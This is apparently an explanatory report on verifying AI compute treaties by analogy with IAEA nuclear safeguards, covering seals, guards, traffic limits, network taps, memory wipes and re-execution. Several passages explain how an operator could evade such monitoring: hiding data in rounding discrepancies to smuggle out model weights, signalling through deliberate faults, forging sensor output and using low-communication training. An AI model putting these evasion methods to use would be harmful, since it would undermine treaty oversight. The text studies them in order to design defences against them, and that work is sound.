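Meta, the American technology company, published figures that allow a rough estimate of how often a seal would be broken. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), its engineers reported 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days of training on 16,384 H100 chips. They traced about 78% of these, or roughly 327, to confirmed or suspected hardware faults. That gives a rate per chip of

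327 ÷ (16,384 × 54) ≈ 0.00037 faults per day

or about 0.033 faults in 90 days. If every fault led to one repair, a site with 100,000 chips would have about 37 repairs a day and 3,300 in 90 days. The estimate could be wrong in either direction. Restarting a server clears some faults without a repair, but Meta counted only faults that interrupted training, so it left out broken parts that the job could run without. Newer chips may also fail at a different rate.

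The table shows what this would mean for seals on units of different sizes at the same site.

| Sealed unit | Chips inside | Seals needed | Average openings per seal in 90 days | Chips in doubt after one opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip | 1 | 100,000 | 0.03 | 1 |
| Server | 8 | 12,500 | 0.3 | 8 |
| Rack | 72 | 1,400 | 2.4 | 72 |
| Hall | 10,000 | 10 | 330 | 10,000 |
| Building | 100,000 | 1 | 3,300 | 100,000 |

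The number of openings for repairs is about the same in every row, because each repair breaks one seal whatever the size of the sealed unit, but larger units leave inspectors more to check afterwards. Rechecking every chip in a rack after each opening would take about 240,000 checks in 90 days, or 20,000 hours at five minutes a check. Sealing each chip would cut this to about 3,300 checks, but it would mean fitting 100,000 seals that can survive the heat and leave room for the cooling. An ordinary seal on a hall or building would be pointless because staff go in and out all day.

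Single-use seals would also overwhelm an inspectorate. Thirty-seven repairs a day would use about 13,500 seals a year at one site, which is more than half the number the IAEA checks worldwide. A country with five million chips would use about 675,000 a year.

The best compromise is probably a reusable electronic seal on each rack and cameras at the exits of each hall. Inspectors could then treat an opening as routine and check it against other records. For example, the seal's log might show that someone opened a rack at 14:10 and closed it at 14:35. The operator's repair record should list a job at that time, the camera should show a technician carrying one part in and one out, and the faulty part should be in a sealed scrap store. Software could compare these records so that inspectors only had to investigate mismatches. The IAEA has much of the necessary equipment, but engineers would still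 have to write the software and adapt it to each operator's repair system.

Seal failures would cause false alarms. With 1,400 rack seals and one failure in every 1,000 uses, more than one seal would fail, on average, each time inspectors read them all. If each boundary had two independent devices and one failed, the other could show whether anything had happened. In the year to mid-2025, the IAEA approved a double system of this kind for a storage facility in Brazil.

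### Why seals might need guards

IAEA seals have to withstand an operator who wants to cheat and may have help from a government. An AI inspectorate might face the best technical agencies of the United States or China, which could buy the same seals and practise defeating them for years.

For this reason, Cankaya's 2026 working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, makes physical security a precondition for everything else. Cankaya considers seals and cameras helpful, but thinks a complete guarantee against tampering by a highly capable opponent is unlikely in the near future, if ever. He therefore assumes that cameras, sensors or even vetted guards of different backgrounds protect the verification equipment for as long as it is in use.

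Cankaya proposes continuous watch over:

- who enters or leaves the data centre, and which devices they handle inside
- whether the servers give off suspicious radio or sound signals
- the cables of the inspectors' own devices, including the network taps that copy or fingerprint data traffic
- the outer perimeter.

Inspectors would check other things occasionally, on random samples:

- the simple optical parts and other analogue components that control where data can flow
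- whether the sensors work as specified, which both sides would test
- who made a given device
- any tamper-evident seals.

Seals are on the second list. In IAEA practice, an intact seal often replaces a new count, but here it would only add to the evidence from people and sensors watching the room. The sensors would also reveal less than an IAEA camera does, because they would send the inspectorate only an alarm.

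Cankaya presents these lists as assertions based on research and conversations with security experts, and invites readers to dispute them. The main argument for them is that a state trying to cheat in secret must avoid being caught even once. It could rehearse an attack on copies of the equipment, but would have to defeat every layer at the same time on each attempt. The argument is weaker if the state can pass off a detected attack as a malfunction, as Cankaya acknowledges. Inspectors would need to learn from tests what ordinary faults look like, and the two sides would have to agree beforehand how to investigate an anomaly.

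Permanent guards would be a large departure from the IAEA's short visits. Staffing one post around the clock takes 168 hours of work a week, or about five people once leave is included. Two guards at one entrance would therefore take ten people, and 50 data centres would need 500, about a fifth of the IAEA's staff of 2,562.

Rival powers have accepted something similar before. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American inspectors watched the gate of a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for 13 years, while Soviet and later Russian inspectors watched a plant in Utah. These inspectors could ignore any vehicle too small to carry a missile, but an AI chip fits in a rucksack, so guards at a data centre would have to search everyone who left.

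### What happened when monitoring stopped in Iran

All of this equipment depends on the host state's continued consent. Iran has withdrawn or restricted that consent several times in the past two decades.

In August 2005 Iran notified the IAEA that it was resuming uranium conversion and removed the seals from the equipment. *Of Broken Seals and Broken Promises* recounts that the Board of Governors held an emergency meeting within days and found Iran in non-compliance in September. In January 2006 Iran removed more seals, at its enrichment plant in Natanz, and in early February the Board referred the case to the UN Security Council. The seals worked, in that nobody disputed what Iran had opened or when, but the Board still took about six months to refer the case.

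The next gap was harder to repair. From February 2021 Iran withheld recordings from some IAEA cameras, and in June 2022 it shut down 27 cameras, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Information Gap on Iran's Nuclear Activities is Getting Bigger, IAEA Warns*. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, said that restoring the record would require extra inspection measures, full records from Iran and a check on whether the stored recordings were complete. Even then, he expected considerable difficulty confirming how many centrifuges Iran had. Centrifuges, which enrich uranium, are made in factories, as chips are. Iran later let the IAEA reinstall some cameras, but these can't show what workshops produced while the cameras were off.

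Israel attacked Iranian nuclear facilities between 13 and 24 June 2025, and the United States struck three of them on 22 June. The IAEA stopped its inspections immediately but returned to the undamaged Bushehr power plant at the end of August. By November, inspectors had visited many of the other undamaged facilities (IAEA, 2025). All field verification stopped again in February 2026, according to Grossi's June 2026 statement to the IAEA Board, and a new war began on 28 February.

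In November 2026 IAEA inspectors still had no access to the Iranian sites bombed in June 2025. Their only inspections in the previous quarter were at Bushehr, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and European Powers Press Iran to Restore IAEA Site Access* (2026). The IAEA's estimate of Iran's highly enriched uranium still dated from 13 June 2025, and the agency could not establish the stockpile's current size, composition or location.

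The agency knows even less about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Iran declared the plant on 12 June 2025, and inspectors planned to visit the next day, but the bombing began that day. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) quotes a confidential report from November 2026 in which the IAEA says it does not know exactly where the plant is or whether the plant contains nuclear material.

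Iran blames the attacks for the gap. Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026) reports that Iran's ambassador to the IAEA, Reza Najafi, argued that holding Iran responsible would mean blaming the victim. The gap has the same effect on the accounts whoever is responsible. Data centres would also be plausible targets in a war between AI powers, and a government under attack would have reason to keep foreign inspectors and their sensors away from any that survived.

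### How long a gap an AI treaty could tolerate

The IAEA went 17 months, from June 2025 to November 2026, without checking Iran's most sensitive uranium. In a gap that long, about 5,600 of the older AI chips could together perform 10^26 FLOP.

With more chips, a much shorter gap would be enough. The table again assumes a limit of 10^26 FLOP and chips running at 40% of top speed.

| Connected chips no longer monitored | Days to reach 10^26 FLOP with older chips (10^15 operations per second) | With newer chips (2.25 × 10^15) |
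|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 289 | 129 |
| 32,000 | 90 | 40 |
| 100,000 | 29 | 13 |
| 300,000 | 10 | 4 |

The IAEA's timeliness goal for highly enriched uranium is one month. A state with 100,000 older chips at one site would finish a forbidden run in about that time, and with newer chips it would finish more than two weeks sooner. The inspectorate would therefore need to base its timeliness goal on the largest group of connected chips at a site. At the biggest sites, the goal would be a few days.

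Remote monitoring could give warning that quickly. If a data centre's sensors reported every few minutes, the inspectorate would know within the hour that they had stopped. Cankaya notes that a cheat who disabled the monitoring devices would also have to forge their output to avoid being noticed. Deciding how to respond would take longer. In 2005 the Board took days to meet and about six months to refer Iran to the Security Council. Even a 90-day training run would have ended halfway through that period.

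An AI treaty would have to settle in advance part of the response to a monitoring failure. It could require an operator to shut down any hall whose monitoring had failed until inspectors restored the monitoring. Honest operators would resist a rule that let a broken cable idle thousands of expensive chips, so negotiators would probably have to allow a short grace period and require backup sensors. A government determined to break the treaty would ignore the rule, but within days other states would have a clear violation to act on.

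Restoring the count after a gap would be easier for chips than for uranium in Iran. Uranium that has been unobserved for 17 months may be buried, moved or further enriched, whereas inspectors readmitted to a data centre could compare every chip with the register. But even if all 100,000 were in place, inspectors would not know what the chips had computed during the gap. The operator could offer its logs for the missing weeks, but inspectors would have little way of verifying them without an independent record made at the time.

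## Establishing what the chips computed

Nuclear material changes when someone uses it. Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235. Enrichment raises that share in the product and lowers it in the waste, and an inspector can still measure both years later. Used reactor fuel contains plutonium and radioactive by-products such as caesium-137, in amounts that depend on how long the fuel was in the reactor and the reactor's power during that time. An inspector can therefore check the operator's account against the material afterwards.

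An AI chip carries no comparable trace. Its circuits look the same after a forbidden training run as after 90 days of answering customers' queries. Its working memory loses its contents when the power goes off or the next job overwrites them. The only lasting product of the run is a file of weights, which may be in another country by the time inspectors arrive. Inspectors therefore have to gather evidence while the chips are running, or at least require the operator to make a record during the run that it cannot change later.

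### The nearest nuclear relatives

The IAEA also has instruments that measure a process as it happens, with no inspector present, such as the automatic fuel counters at CANDU reactors. At some enrichment plants, a monitor on a pipe counts the gamma rays that uranium-235 emits at a characteristic energy. Pressure and temperature sensors show how much uranium gas the pipe contains in total, and the two results together give the enrichment level.

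The IAEA tool most similar to AI compute monitoring is probably the power monitor used at some research reactors. It measures the flow and temperature of the cooling water, which show how much heat the reactor produces. A reactor that runs on natural uranium makes roughly one gram of plutonium per megawatt-day, so at 25 megawatts it would need about 320 days to make 8 kg, which the IAEA defines as a significant quantity. Inspectors can use the heat record to estimate the most plutonium the reactor could have made, much as they could use a data centre's electricity record to estimate the most computation its chips could have done.

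All these monitors work unattended, do not interfere with the operator's process and produce figures that inspectors compare with a declaration. AI monitors would do the same. But unlike the energy of a gamma ray, which no operator can change, the power use and data traffic of an AI workload depend on software that the operator writes. Inspectors would therefore have to retest their AI monitors whenever developers changed their methods.

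### Reading power and traffic patterns

The least intrusive method is workload classification, which infers the type of job from measurements such as power use, temperature, memory use and the volume of network traffic. Large training runs tend to alternate between calculation and bursts of communication for weeks, while inference rises and falls with customer demand. Inspectors would first record measurements from known jobs on the same type of hardware. Software would then compare these with measurements from the monitored site and flag any job that did not match the operator's declaration.

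Cankaya cites a demonstration by Hausenloy and Li, who gave such measurements to a language model. It classified the job as training or inference, estimated the size of the model being trained or run, and listed its confidence level and the signals supporting its conclusions.

Inspectors can also estimate total compute from power readings. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes an 18-month project by a start-up to test this and other methods on two servers with 16 H100 chips between them. One of its targets is to estimate compute from power to within 10%. At a site with 100,000 chips, a 10% error would equal the output of 10,000 chips, and 10,000 chips of the older type would need 289 days to perform 10^26 FLOP. At a site with a million chips, the same percentage error could conceal a run of that size in 29 days. Power meters would therefore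 give a useful ceiling on compute at a medium-sized site but a poor one at the largest.

Inspectors would need to install meters on the supply lines or racks and protect them from the operator. The meters are ordinary equipment. The software that classifies jobs is less mature, because it may work on cooperative operators but fail when an operator deliberately changes how a job runs. Some legitimate jobs are also hard to label. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers and developers use the scores those answers receive to adjust it, so most of the computing is inference although the purpose is training. A mismatch would be a good reason for inspectors to look more closely, but weak evidence of a violation by itself.

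### Limiting the traffic between groups of chips

Inspectors could also make forbidden training impractical by limiting the traffic between groups of chips. In a large training run, many copies of a model work on different parts of the data and have to combine their adjustments to the weights after each step. In inference, the copies can work independently, so the limit would hardly affect it.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, estimate the difference for DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion weights. At two bytes per weight, a full set of adjustments takes up 1.34 terabytes (TB). If each group of chips has to send and receive one set every ten seconds, the traffic is

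2 × 1.34 × 10^12 bytes ÷ 10 seconds ≈ 2.7 × 10^11 bytes per second

For inference, they assume that each chip produces up to 10,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) per second, at two bytes per token. A rack of 72 chips then needs

72 × 10,000 × 2 ≈ 1.4 × 10^6 bytes per second

Training needs almost 200,000 times as much.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested the idea in a project that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) supervised and published in July 2026. They rented two servers, each with two A100s (an older Nvidia chip), and joined them with a single network link. They installed a small program on each server to report the traffic, and settled on a limit of 1 megabyte (MB) per second.

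| Workload | Traffic between the two servers |
|---|---|
| Standard training of two language models | 2,000–3,000 MB per second, sustained |
| Low-communication training | Almost none, with peaks of 150–200 MB per second |
| Answering text queries | About 0.01 MB per second |
| Generating images | Peaks of about 0.7 MB per second |
| Generating short videos | Below 1 MB per second, with longer gaps between bursts |

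The low-communication run used DiLoCo, a published method in which each server trains alone for many steps (500 in this run) before the two combine their results. This cut total traffic from over 10 TB to about 100 gigabytes (GB), but the remaining bursts still far exceeded the limit and set off the alarm.

The limit would work better as an alarm than as a physical cap. The standard run's 10 TB would take about an hour and a half to send at 2,000 MB per second, and almost four months through a link capped at 1 MB per second. The low-communication run's 100 GB would take only about 28 hours through the capped link. On these rough figures, the cap would slow standard training some 2,000-fold but low-communication training only about 20-fold.

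The cap would be much more effective against a very large model. One set of adjustments for a model the size of DeepSeek-R1 would take more than 15 days to cross the link, so a developer could complete fewer than six exchanges in 90 days. Compression would shorten the transfer time, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin consider advances in distributed training the main threat to the method.

The limit's usefulness also depends on the treaty's threshold, because chips within a group can still communicate freely. A group of 72 newer chips, each performing 2.25 × 10^15 operations per second at 40% utilisation, would need about 49 years to reach 10^26 FLOP, but only about six months to reach 10^24 FLOP, the threshold in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. Inspectors enforcing the lower threshold would need smaller groups or another method.

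The software version took little work, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin think a company's engineers could install something similar in a couple of person-weeks. But the software runs on the operator's own machines, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin concede that the operator could easily falsify the software's reports. A treaty would need separate limiting devices that inspectors could seal and watch, or the removal of the fast cables between groups. Amodo Design, a hardware engineering firm, has built a prototype limiter for individual server trays.

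Inspectors would also have to adjust the limit to each site. The 1 MB per second that suited four chips is slightly less than the estimated needs of a busy 72-chip rack. Loading a model onto the chips also exceeds the limit, so operators would need an approved way to do it. One option is to place the weights on a server that inspectors trust and release them only after checking that the weights are permitted. Even a well-chosen limit couldn't show which model was answering users, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin leave open whether it would stop reinforcement learning.

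Nuclear inspectors make a similar check at enrichment plants. Operators connect centrifuges in groups called cascades, and by connecting the cascades differently they can use the same machines to make more highly enriched uranium. Inspectors therefore examine the pipework as well as the product. On an unannounced visit to Iran's Fordow plant in January 2023, they found that Iran had changed the connections between two cascades without declaring it. Checking connections would also work well in a data centre, although technicians can move cables much faster than pipes.

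### Taps and commitments

Network taps would give inspectors much more detail. In outline, they would work like this:

1. A device on each cable copies the data passing through it.
2. The tap turns each batch of data into a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single character. It sends only this code, the commitment, to the inspectorate.
3. The operator keeps the original data and a log of the job that each batch belongs to.
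4. Weeks or months later, inspectors pick commitments at random, and the operator has to produce data that give the same codes.
5. Equipment inside the data centre checks by re-execution that the declared job really produces those data, and tells the inspectorate only whether they passed.

An operator could still lie in the log, but it would have to do so without knowing which batches inspectors would choose. "Mailbox" declarations at nuclear fuel plants use the same idea.

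Inspectors could place taps at the edge of the data centre or on the links inside it. Cankaya estimates in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that taps at the edge would cost less than 0.01% of the data centre's price, because relatively little data crosses that boundary. Taps on the internal links would cost about 0.2% to 1.5%. Those links carry so much data that inspectors would probably have to record random samples, and the taps must not weaken or delay the signals. Copper cables, which connect chips over short distances, are even harder to tap. A tap can split the light in a glass fibre, but it has to read an electrical signal and send it again.

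#### A gateway that neither side has to trust

The inspectorate worries that the operator will hide information in the traffic passing through a tap, and the operator worries that its secrets will leak through the tap. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes a gateway that addresses both concerns. The University of Oxford's Martin AI Governance Initiative published the design in April 2026.

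All traffic in and out of the data centre would pass through the gateway. The gateway would overwrite any fields in a packet's address label that the sender can fill freely, since these could carry a hidden message. When the gateway needed random numbers, both sides would help generate them so that neither could use them to send a message. It would also release packets on a fixed schedule, because their timing could carry information too.

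A passive splitter would protect the operator by giving it a copy of everything the tap sent to the inspectorate. The operator could calculate the same hashes from its own data and confirm that nothing else had left the building. Neither side would have to trust the other's processors. They would only have to agree that the glass splitters worked properly, which they could check under a microscope.

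A hash hides the data it was computed from only if that data is hard to guess. If each hash covered a single word of a chatbot's answer, an inspectorate could hash every likely word and find the match. Cankaya and colleagues therefore recommend putting at least ten tokens in each message, or computing each hash over a batch of about 100 packets.

They also estimate how much an operator would have to store. In a deliberately wasteful case, 100,000 chips each produce 2,000 tokens per second and send every token in its own message of about 200 bytes:

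100,000 × 2,000 × 200 = 4 × 10^10 bytes per second

That is 40 GB per second, or about 1,260 petabytes (PB) a year. The inspectorate would have to keep another 200 PB of hashes. At early 2026 prices, hard drives for the operator's share would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of such a data centre. Sensible batching could cut the storage needed by several orders of magnitude.

Nobody had built the gateway when the paper appeared. Cankaya and colleagues simulated it in Python, and the simulation processed about 39 megabits per second, roughly 1/8,000 of the traffic in their wasteful case. They point out that other engineers have already run the main components at 100 gigabits per second or more, and they expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

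#### What could still get out

The biggest remaining leak is through the AI's answers. Rerunning a job on different hardware can give slightly different results because of rounding, so inspectors have to tolerate small discrepancies, and an operator could hide information in them. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that these discrepancies could carry about 0.1 bits per token. For 200,000 chips working at full speed, that comes to 40 megabits per second, enough to send a 1 TB model out of the building in under three days.

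This assumes that the operator controls every answer, but the result is bad enough that the whole scheme requires exact re-execution. Developers have made progress on this. In April 2026, the Chinese company DeepSeek released software that gives identical results on each run, reportedly with little loss of speed.

Taps at the edge also record only what crosses the boundary, so they might capture little sign of a forbidden model that an operator trained and used inside the same building. To watch training itself, inspectors would have to treat the whole training cluster as one closed unit or tap the internal links. Either way, they would also need guards and shielding to rule out other connections.

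In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, Amodo Design says it is building a pilot that combines taps with re-execution on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. The pilot should give a better idea than a simulation of how the parts work together, though a single rack has few of the installation problems of a full data centre.

### Emptying the memory

A hidden training run has to store its progress in memory between steps. If inspectors could periodically erase all the memory in a data centre and confirm that nothing had survived, they could limit how much training an operator accumulated in secret. Operators of nuclear plants that handle powders and liquids do something comparable when they flush pipes and tanks before an inventory.

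Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* describes tests of this method. The inspectors' computer sends the operator's machine a starting number, and the machine has to calculate enough further numbers from it to fill its entire memory. The inspectors' computer then asks for the numbers at random locations, with a deadline too short for the machine to recalculate them. If the answers are right and on time, the machine must have stored the numbers, which leaves no room for anything else.

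Amodo Design first ran this on a Raspberry Pi 5, a computer the size of a bank card, and overwrote more than 1,900 MB of its 2 GB of memory along with an attached disk. On a server with H200 chips, the calculation was too slow. To prevent shortcuts, the machine has to calculate about 2,000 times as many numbers as it stores, which would have taken about 61 hours for 130 GB of ordinary memory. The engineers then divided the memory into small sections and calculated the numbers for each section in parallel. Scaling up from those tests, they estimate that a tray of Nvidia's newer GB200 system would take 43 minutes.

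A 43-minute wipe every day would take up about 3% of an operator's computing time. Wiping the disks could take much longer. Amodo Design's test drive was advertised as writing 4,000 MB per second but averaged about 160 MB per second over a full terabyte. At that rate, wiping a GB200 system with 15 TB of disk could take more than 24 hours, so a daily wipe would leave no time for work. The simplest remedy might be to keep the disks away from the chips, in separate storage with its own controls.

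The wipe also has to cover all connected machines at once, since an operator could otherwise move data between them. Some memory would always be left unwiped, because the machine needs a basic operating system to do the wiping. Amodo Design expects to get this amount below about 1 GB, but has not yet worked out how to erase the memory in network switches.

### Records kept on the chip

Chips could also record their own activity. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes adding a "guarantee processor" to each AI chip and protecting it with a secure enclosure. Proposed uses include a log for auditors and a count of the operations performed across many chips. That count would be the most direct way to enforce a limit on training compute, if the processors could combine their figures for a run spread over thousands of chips.

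Some current chips offer a simpler version, called attestation, in which a protected part of the chip signs a statement about the software the chip is running. Lucid Computing plans to use attestation to show which model is loaded, and to compare the result with power readings, network measurements and a signed list of declared jobs. A government-funded institute will host the equipment and try to defeat it, using a test plan that Lucid Computing will not see beforehand. The two sides have agreed to publish the results even if the system fails. The company says the system will not be strong enough for a treaty.

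The basic weakness is that the inspectorate has to trust the chip. Cankaya doubts that rival powers would ever do so. He cites researchers who sabotaged a chip by changing only the chemical treatment of its silicon. Because they added no circuits and left the layout unchanged, the sabotage was almost impossible to find even with an electron microscope.

Nuclear experience supports his doubts. Researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics for inspecting warheads that two rival states could both trust. According to Cankaya, they succeeded only with extremely simple chips. His design therefore uses simple external devices and has each side check the other's results with its own processors.

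### A few years of serious effort

Harack and colleagues estimated that verifying rules on data centres could take a few years of serious effort, based on deliberately pessimistic assumptions about technology and politics. They still concluded that many agreements would need no speculative advances. Some could rely on existing hardware, while others would require large investments in new equipment and its installation.

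Cankaya's paper for MIRI, from June 2026, lists the research questions still open for each component. The table gives the main ones.

| Component | What exists | What is unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Taps at the data centre's edge | Commercial taps and a design for the gateway | What traffic normally crosses the boundary, and how to install and power the taps securely |
| Taps on internal links | Passive optical splitters | Whether splitting the light works reliably at the highest speeds |
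| Removal of hidden signals | A reprogrammed commercial network switch | A version built into fixed circuits, which would be harder to tamper with |
| Memory checks | Early wiping tests | Telling from response times which server holds the data |
| Shielding | Specialist filters and enclosures for secret facilities | Versions that factories could mass-produce cheaply |
| Software that judges the records | Demonstrations | Resistance to deliberate deception, with few false alarms |

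Most of these are engineering problems, which is consistent with the estimate of a few years. But that estimate assumes a serious effort, and the work published in 2026 is small: a network test on four chips, a simulated gateway and memory wiping on a few machines. Lucid Computing reports that Amodo Design's own review of the field found good progress on algorithms, but rated three areas as not on track: securing re-execution servers, installing taps reliably and physical security. The review also found that nobody had begun adversarial tests of re-execution.

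Those tests may affect the timetable more than the remaining inventions do. Engineers can build a prototype in months, but two rival governments would want to attack it repeatedly before they relied on it. If funding stayed at the 2026 level, having a system ready in a few years would be optimistic. Bandwidth limits and power meters could come into use sooner if governments treated them as a way to build confidence between companies or friendly states.

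### Whether total compute is worth measuring

Even if all this works, a critic could object that inspectors would be measuring the wrong thing. Two training runs that use the same amount of compute may produce a harmless model and a dangerous one. Better algorithms and small-scale use of finished models further weaken the link between compute and danger.

Cankaya largely agrees. He expects total training compute, or the split between training and inference, to be too coarse a measure to catch secret development. His examples of possible treaty rules include reporting every model during and after training, running only approved models, banning certain uses such as large-scale fraud, and keeping an AI's written reasoning understandable to people. Inspectors could not check compliance with any of these rules from a FLOP total.

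His answer is to collect more detailed records. If the evidence identified every forward pass (a single run of data through a model), inspectors could check the same records against many rules. They could also recheck old records with better software, so a cheater would have to anticipate methods not yet invented. Negotiators could change the rules without replacing the equipment.

This is convincing for rules about which model ran, because inspectors can check whether the model exactly matches one on an approved list. It is less convincing for rules about what the model was used for. Deciding whether a conversation helped someone commit fraud takes judgement, and at millions of workloads a day, other AI systems would have to make most of those judgements. A determined operator might be able to mislead them. Inspectors' equipment would also have to process customers' private data. Negotiators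 could not use any of these records to determine which models are dangerous enough to ban.

Inspectors could still use total compute to check that the records were complete. Suppose the declared jobs at a site with 100,000 older chips accounted for only 80% of the work the chips could have done. The remaining 20% would be equivalent to 20,000 chips, enough to reach 10^26 FLOP in about 144 days. Inspectors would want to know whether that capacity had been idle or used for undeclared work. This check is the closest that AI monitoring comes to a nuclear material balance, which inspectors use to detect missing plutonium.

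### How much comes from nuclear practice

Little of the IAEA's measuring equipment would help establish what the chips computed. Finance and telecommunications offer better technical precedents. Cankaya notes that the operator of the Frankfurt stock exchange uses 60 devices to copy and time-stamp trading traffic, and that about 100 American network providers have equipment for court-ordered interception. But those devices are used by an owner or a national authority that trusts them, and they don't have to withstand a hostile government.

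Nuclear procedures, such as mailbox declarations and checks on how the parts of a plant connect, are more useful. Researchers working on warhead inspection have also built systems that analyse secret measurements and show inspectors only a pass or fail, as the re-execution equipment in a data centre would. One such system, CIVET, uses simple hardware that both sides can examine and software they develop together.

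The IAEA's engineers have skills that AI companies may lack. They know how to keep unattended instruments running for years in a building that someone else controls, and how to tell a broken sensor from a suspicious one. With some retraining, they could help design and maintain taps and power meters. People who understand how developers train and run large models would need to interpret the results.

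## Analysing samples: nuclear laboratories and the re-running of AI workloads

Once network taps are running, the inspectorate holds commitments and the operator holds the data behind them. Someone then has to check a selection of those records. The nearest nuclear equivalent to this check is the laboratory work that follows an inspection.

### From a cotton cloth to a safeguards conclusion

Every nuclear plant leaks tiny particles of the material it processes, however carefully its staff work. Inspectors collect these particles by wiping surfaces with cotton cloths about 10 cm across. According to Wagman's *Life cycle of a sample*, the inspector puts each cloth in its own plastic bag, then puts all the bags and paperwork in a larger one, which goes to the IAEA's laboratories by hand or by secure transport. The sampling kit also provides for a check sample before the inspection, which can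 show whether the inspector has brought in particles from somewhere else.

At Seibersdorf, near Vienna, laboratory staff screen the cloths for radioactivity and give them coded labels. According to the IAEA, the code conceals the country and place of collection from the analysts. Inspectors wipe each area several times, which allows the IAEA to send cloths from the same place to different laboratories.

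The main instrument is the mass spectrometer, which gives atoms an electric charge and separates them by weight so that analysts can count uranium-235 and uranium-238 separately. Analysts can dissolve a whole cloth and measure the average, which is called bulk analysis, or examine single particles, which is called particle analysis. If a cloth held 999 particles of natural uranium, with 0.7% uranium-235, and one particle of the same size enriched to 60%, bulk analysis would give about 0.76%, which is close to natural. Particle analysis could find the enriched particle. AI inspectors have a similar choice between measuring a data centre's total compute and examining individual jobs, because one forbidden job would barely change the total but would stand out if they examined it individually.

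The laboratories enter their results in a secure database. IAEA analysts reconcile the measurements from different laboratories and compare them with the state's declaration. The results then go to the team that evaluates the state.

### A network short of capacity

Seibersdorf has one laboratory for nuclear material and another for environmental samples. According to the IAEA, the wider network had 26 qualified laboratories in mid-2025, in 13 countries and at the European Commission. The United States, Russia and China all have laboratories in it, so these rivals already accept that their scientists may analyse samples from one another's allies.

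Inspectors collected 600 environmental samples and 565 samples of nuclear material in 2023, according to IAEA figures. Balsley, Humphrey and Baude (2024) explain in *The IAEA Network of Analytical Laboratories (NWAL) and the Need to Expand* that Seibersdorf analyses nearly all the nuclear material but can analyse at most 20% of the environmental samples. The number of environmental samples had doubled in a decade, while the network had hardly grown. On average, the IAEA took a month longer to fully process a sample than in 2019.

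The IAEA can't fix this quickly, because a new laboratory usually takes two to five years to qualify and then handles only a few dozen samples a year. The University of Western Australia, which qualified in 2012, later doubled its contribution from 20 to 40 samples a year, according to Microscopy Australia.

The IAEA checks the laboratories as well as the samples. It regularly has the laboratories measure comparable material and compares their results, and it uses reference materials of known composition to find errors. The IAEA's *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* (2026) lists 17 capabilities where the agency most needs outside support. Three concern samples: better quality control, more capacity for environmental samples, and methods for finding the age of uranium and plutonium in them.

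### Re-running a workload in an isolated room

In Cankaya's design, the laboratory is a guarded room inside the operator's own data centre, with no uncontrolled connection to the outside. It might need only three racks of computers. The operator trusts one set, the inspectorate trusts another, and a third party supplies the last. Each set has different hardware and software, so that a single flaw is unlikely to affect all three. A check would go as follows:

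1. The inspectorate picks commitments at random and sends the list through a one-way optical link. One end has only a laser and the other only a light detector, which makes it hard to send anything back.
2. The operator loads the original data, its log entry for the job and the technical details needed to repeat it.
3. Each set of computers confirms that the data match the commitments, then re-runs the job and compares the result with the record.
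4. Each set applies the treaty's rules, for example by checking whether the model is on an approved list.
5. If all three sets agree, a short answer leaves the room. It might list only the commitments that the inspectorate asked about or, after a violation, point to the suspicious ones.

The operator's equipment converts the outgoing light signal to electricity and back, which removes anything hidden in the light itself. A glass splitter returns a copy to the inspectorate's computers so they can confirm the operator hasn't changed the answer.

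A check can fail in three ways. If the operator can't produce data that match a commitment, the operator has failed outright. If the data match but the re-run gives a different result, the log may be false or the equipment may be faulty, and both sides have to investigate. If the three sets of computers disagree with one another, no answer leaves the room and the disagreement needs an explanation.

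Even a blocked answer can leak information. The inspectorate's computers could deliberately give a wrong result to signal a single "yes" about the operator's secrets. With one check a day, they could send out a 256-bit encryption key in 256 days, using about 128 deliberate faults. Cankaya therefore wants the two sides to agree beforehand how many faults they will tolerate. A limit of a few faults a year would expose this trick long before the whole key was sent.

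The design also uses a form of blind analysis. Re-running a large model requires fast commercial chips, which neither side fully trusts. A small, simple computer therefore gives the fast chips the inputs but withholds the recorded result. If the chips had that result, a hidden program could copy it without doing the computation.

A swipe sample can pick up particles from work that the operator never recorded, so it helps inspectors check both the correctness and the completeness of the operator's records. Re-execution only shows whether a recorded job is genuine, so inspectors still need taps, memory checks and guards to make sure that no job went unrecorded.

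### Why an honest re-run can give different numbers

AI chips round their results, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Suppose a chip kept only three digits and added 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it added 100 and 0.4 first, it would round 100.4 to 100, and adding the second 0.4 would again give 100. If it added the two small numbers first, it would get 0.8, then 100.8, which rounds to 101.

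Real chips keep more digits, but a model adds up thousands of numbers at a time, and the chips divide each sum among many small processors. How they divide it depends on the type of chip, the software, the number of chips sharing the model and the number of requests they are handling together. The resulting differences are usually tiny. Occasionally, however, two possible next words are almost equally likely, and a tiny difference changes which one the model produces. The rest of the answer may then be completely different.

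Inspectors can avoid this last problem by giving the model the recorded text and checking, word by word, whether the model would plausibly have produced it. This is also faster than generating the answer again, because the chips can process all the words at once. But the computers being tested must then receive the text, so inspectors have to withhold a different result, such as intermediate numbers that the operator recorded.

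Inspectors would set a tolerance by re-running many honestly reported jobs on different equipment and measuring how much the results vary. The table is based on an assumed 3,000 checks a day and assumes that discrepancies follow a normal distribution.

| Tolerance (standard deviations) | Chance that an honest job fails | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.6% | about 137 a day |
| 3 | 0.27% | about 8 a day |
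| 4 | 0.006% | one every 5 days |
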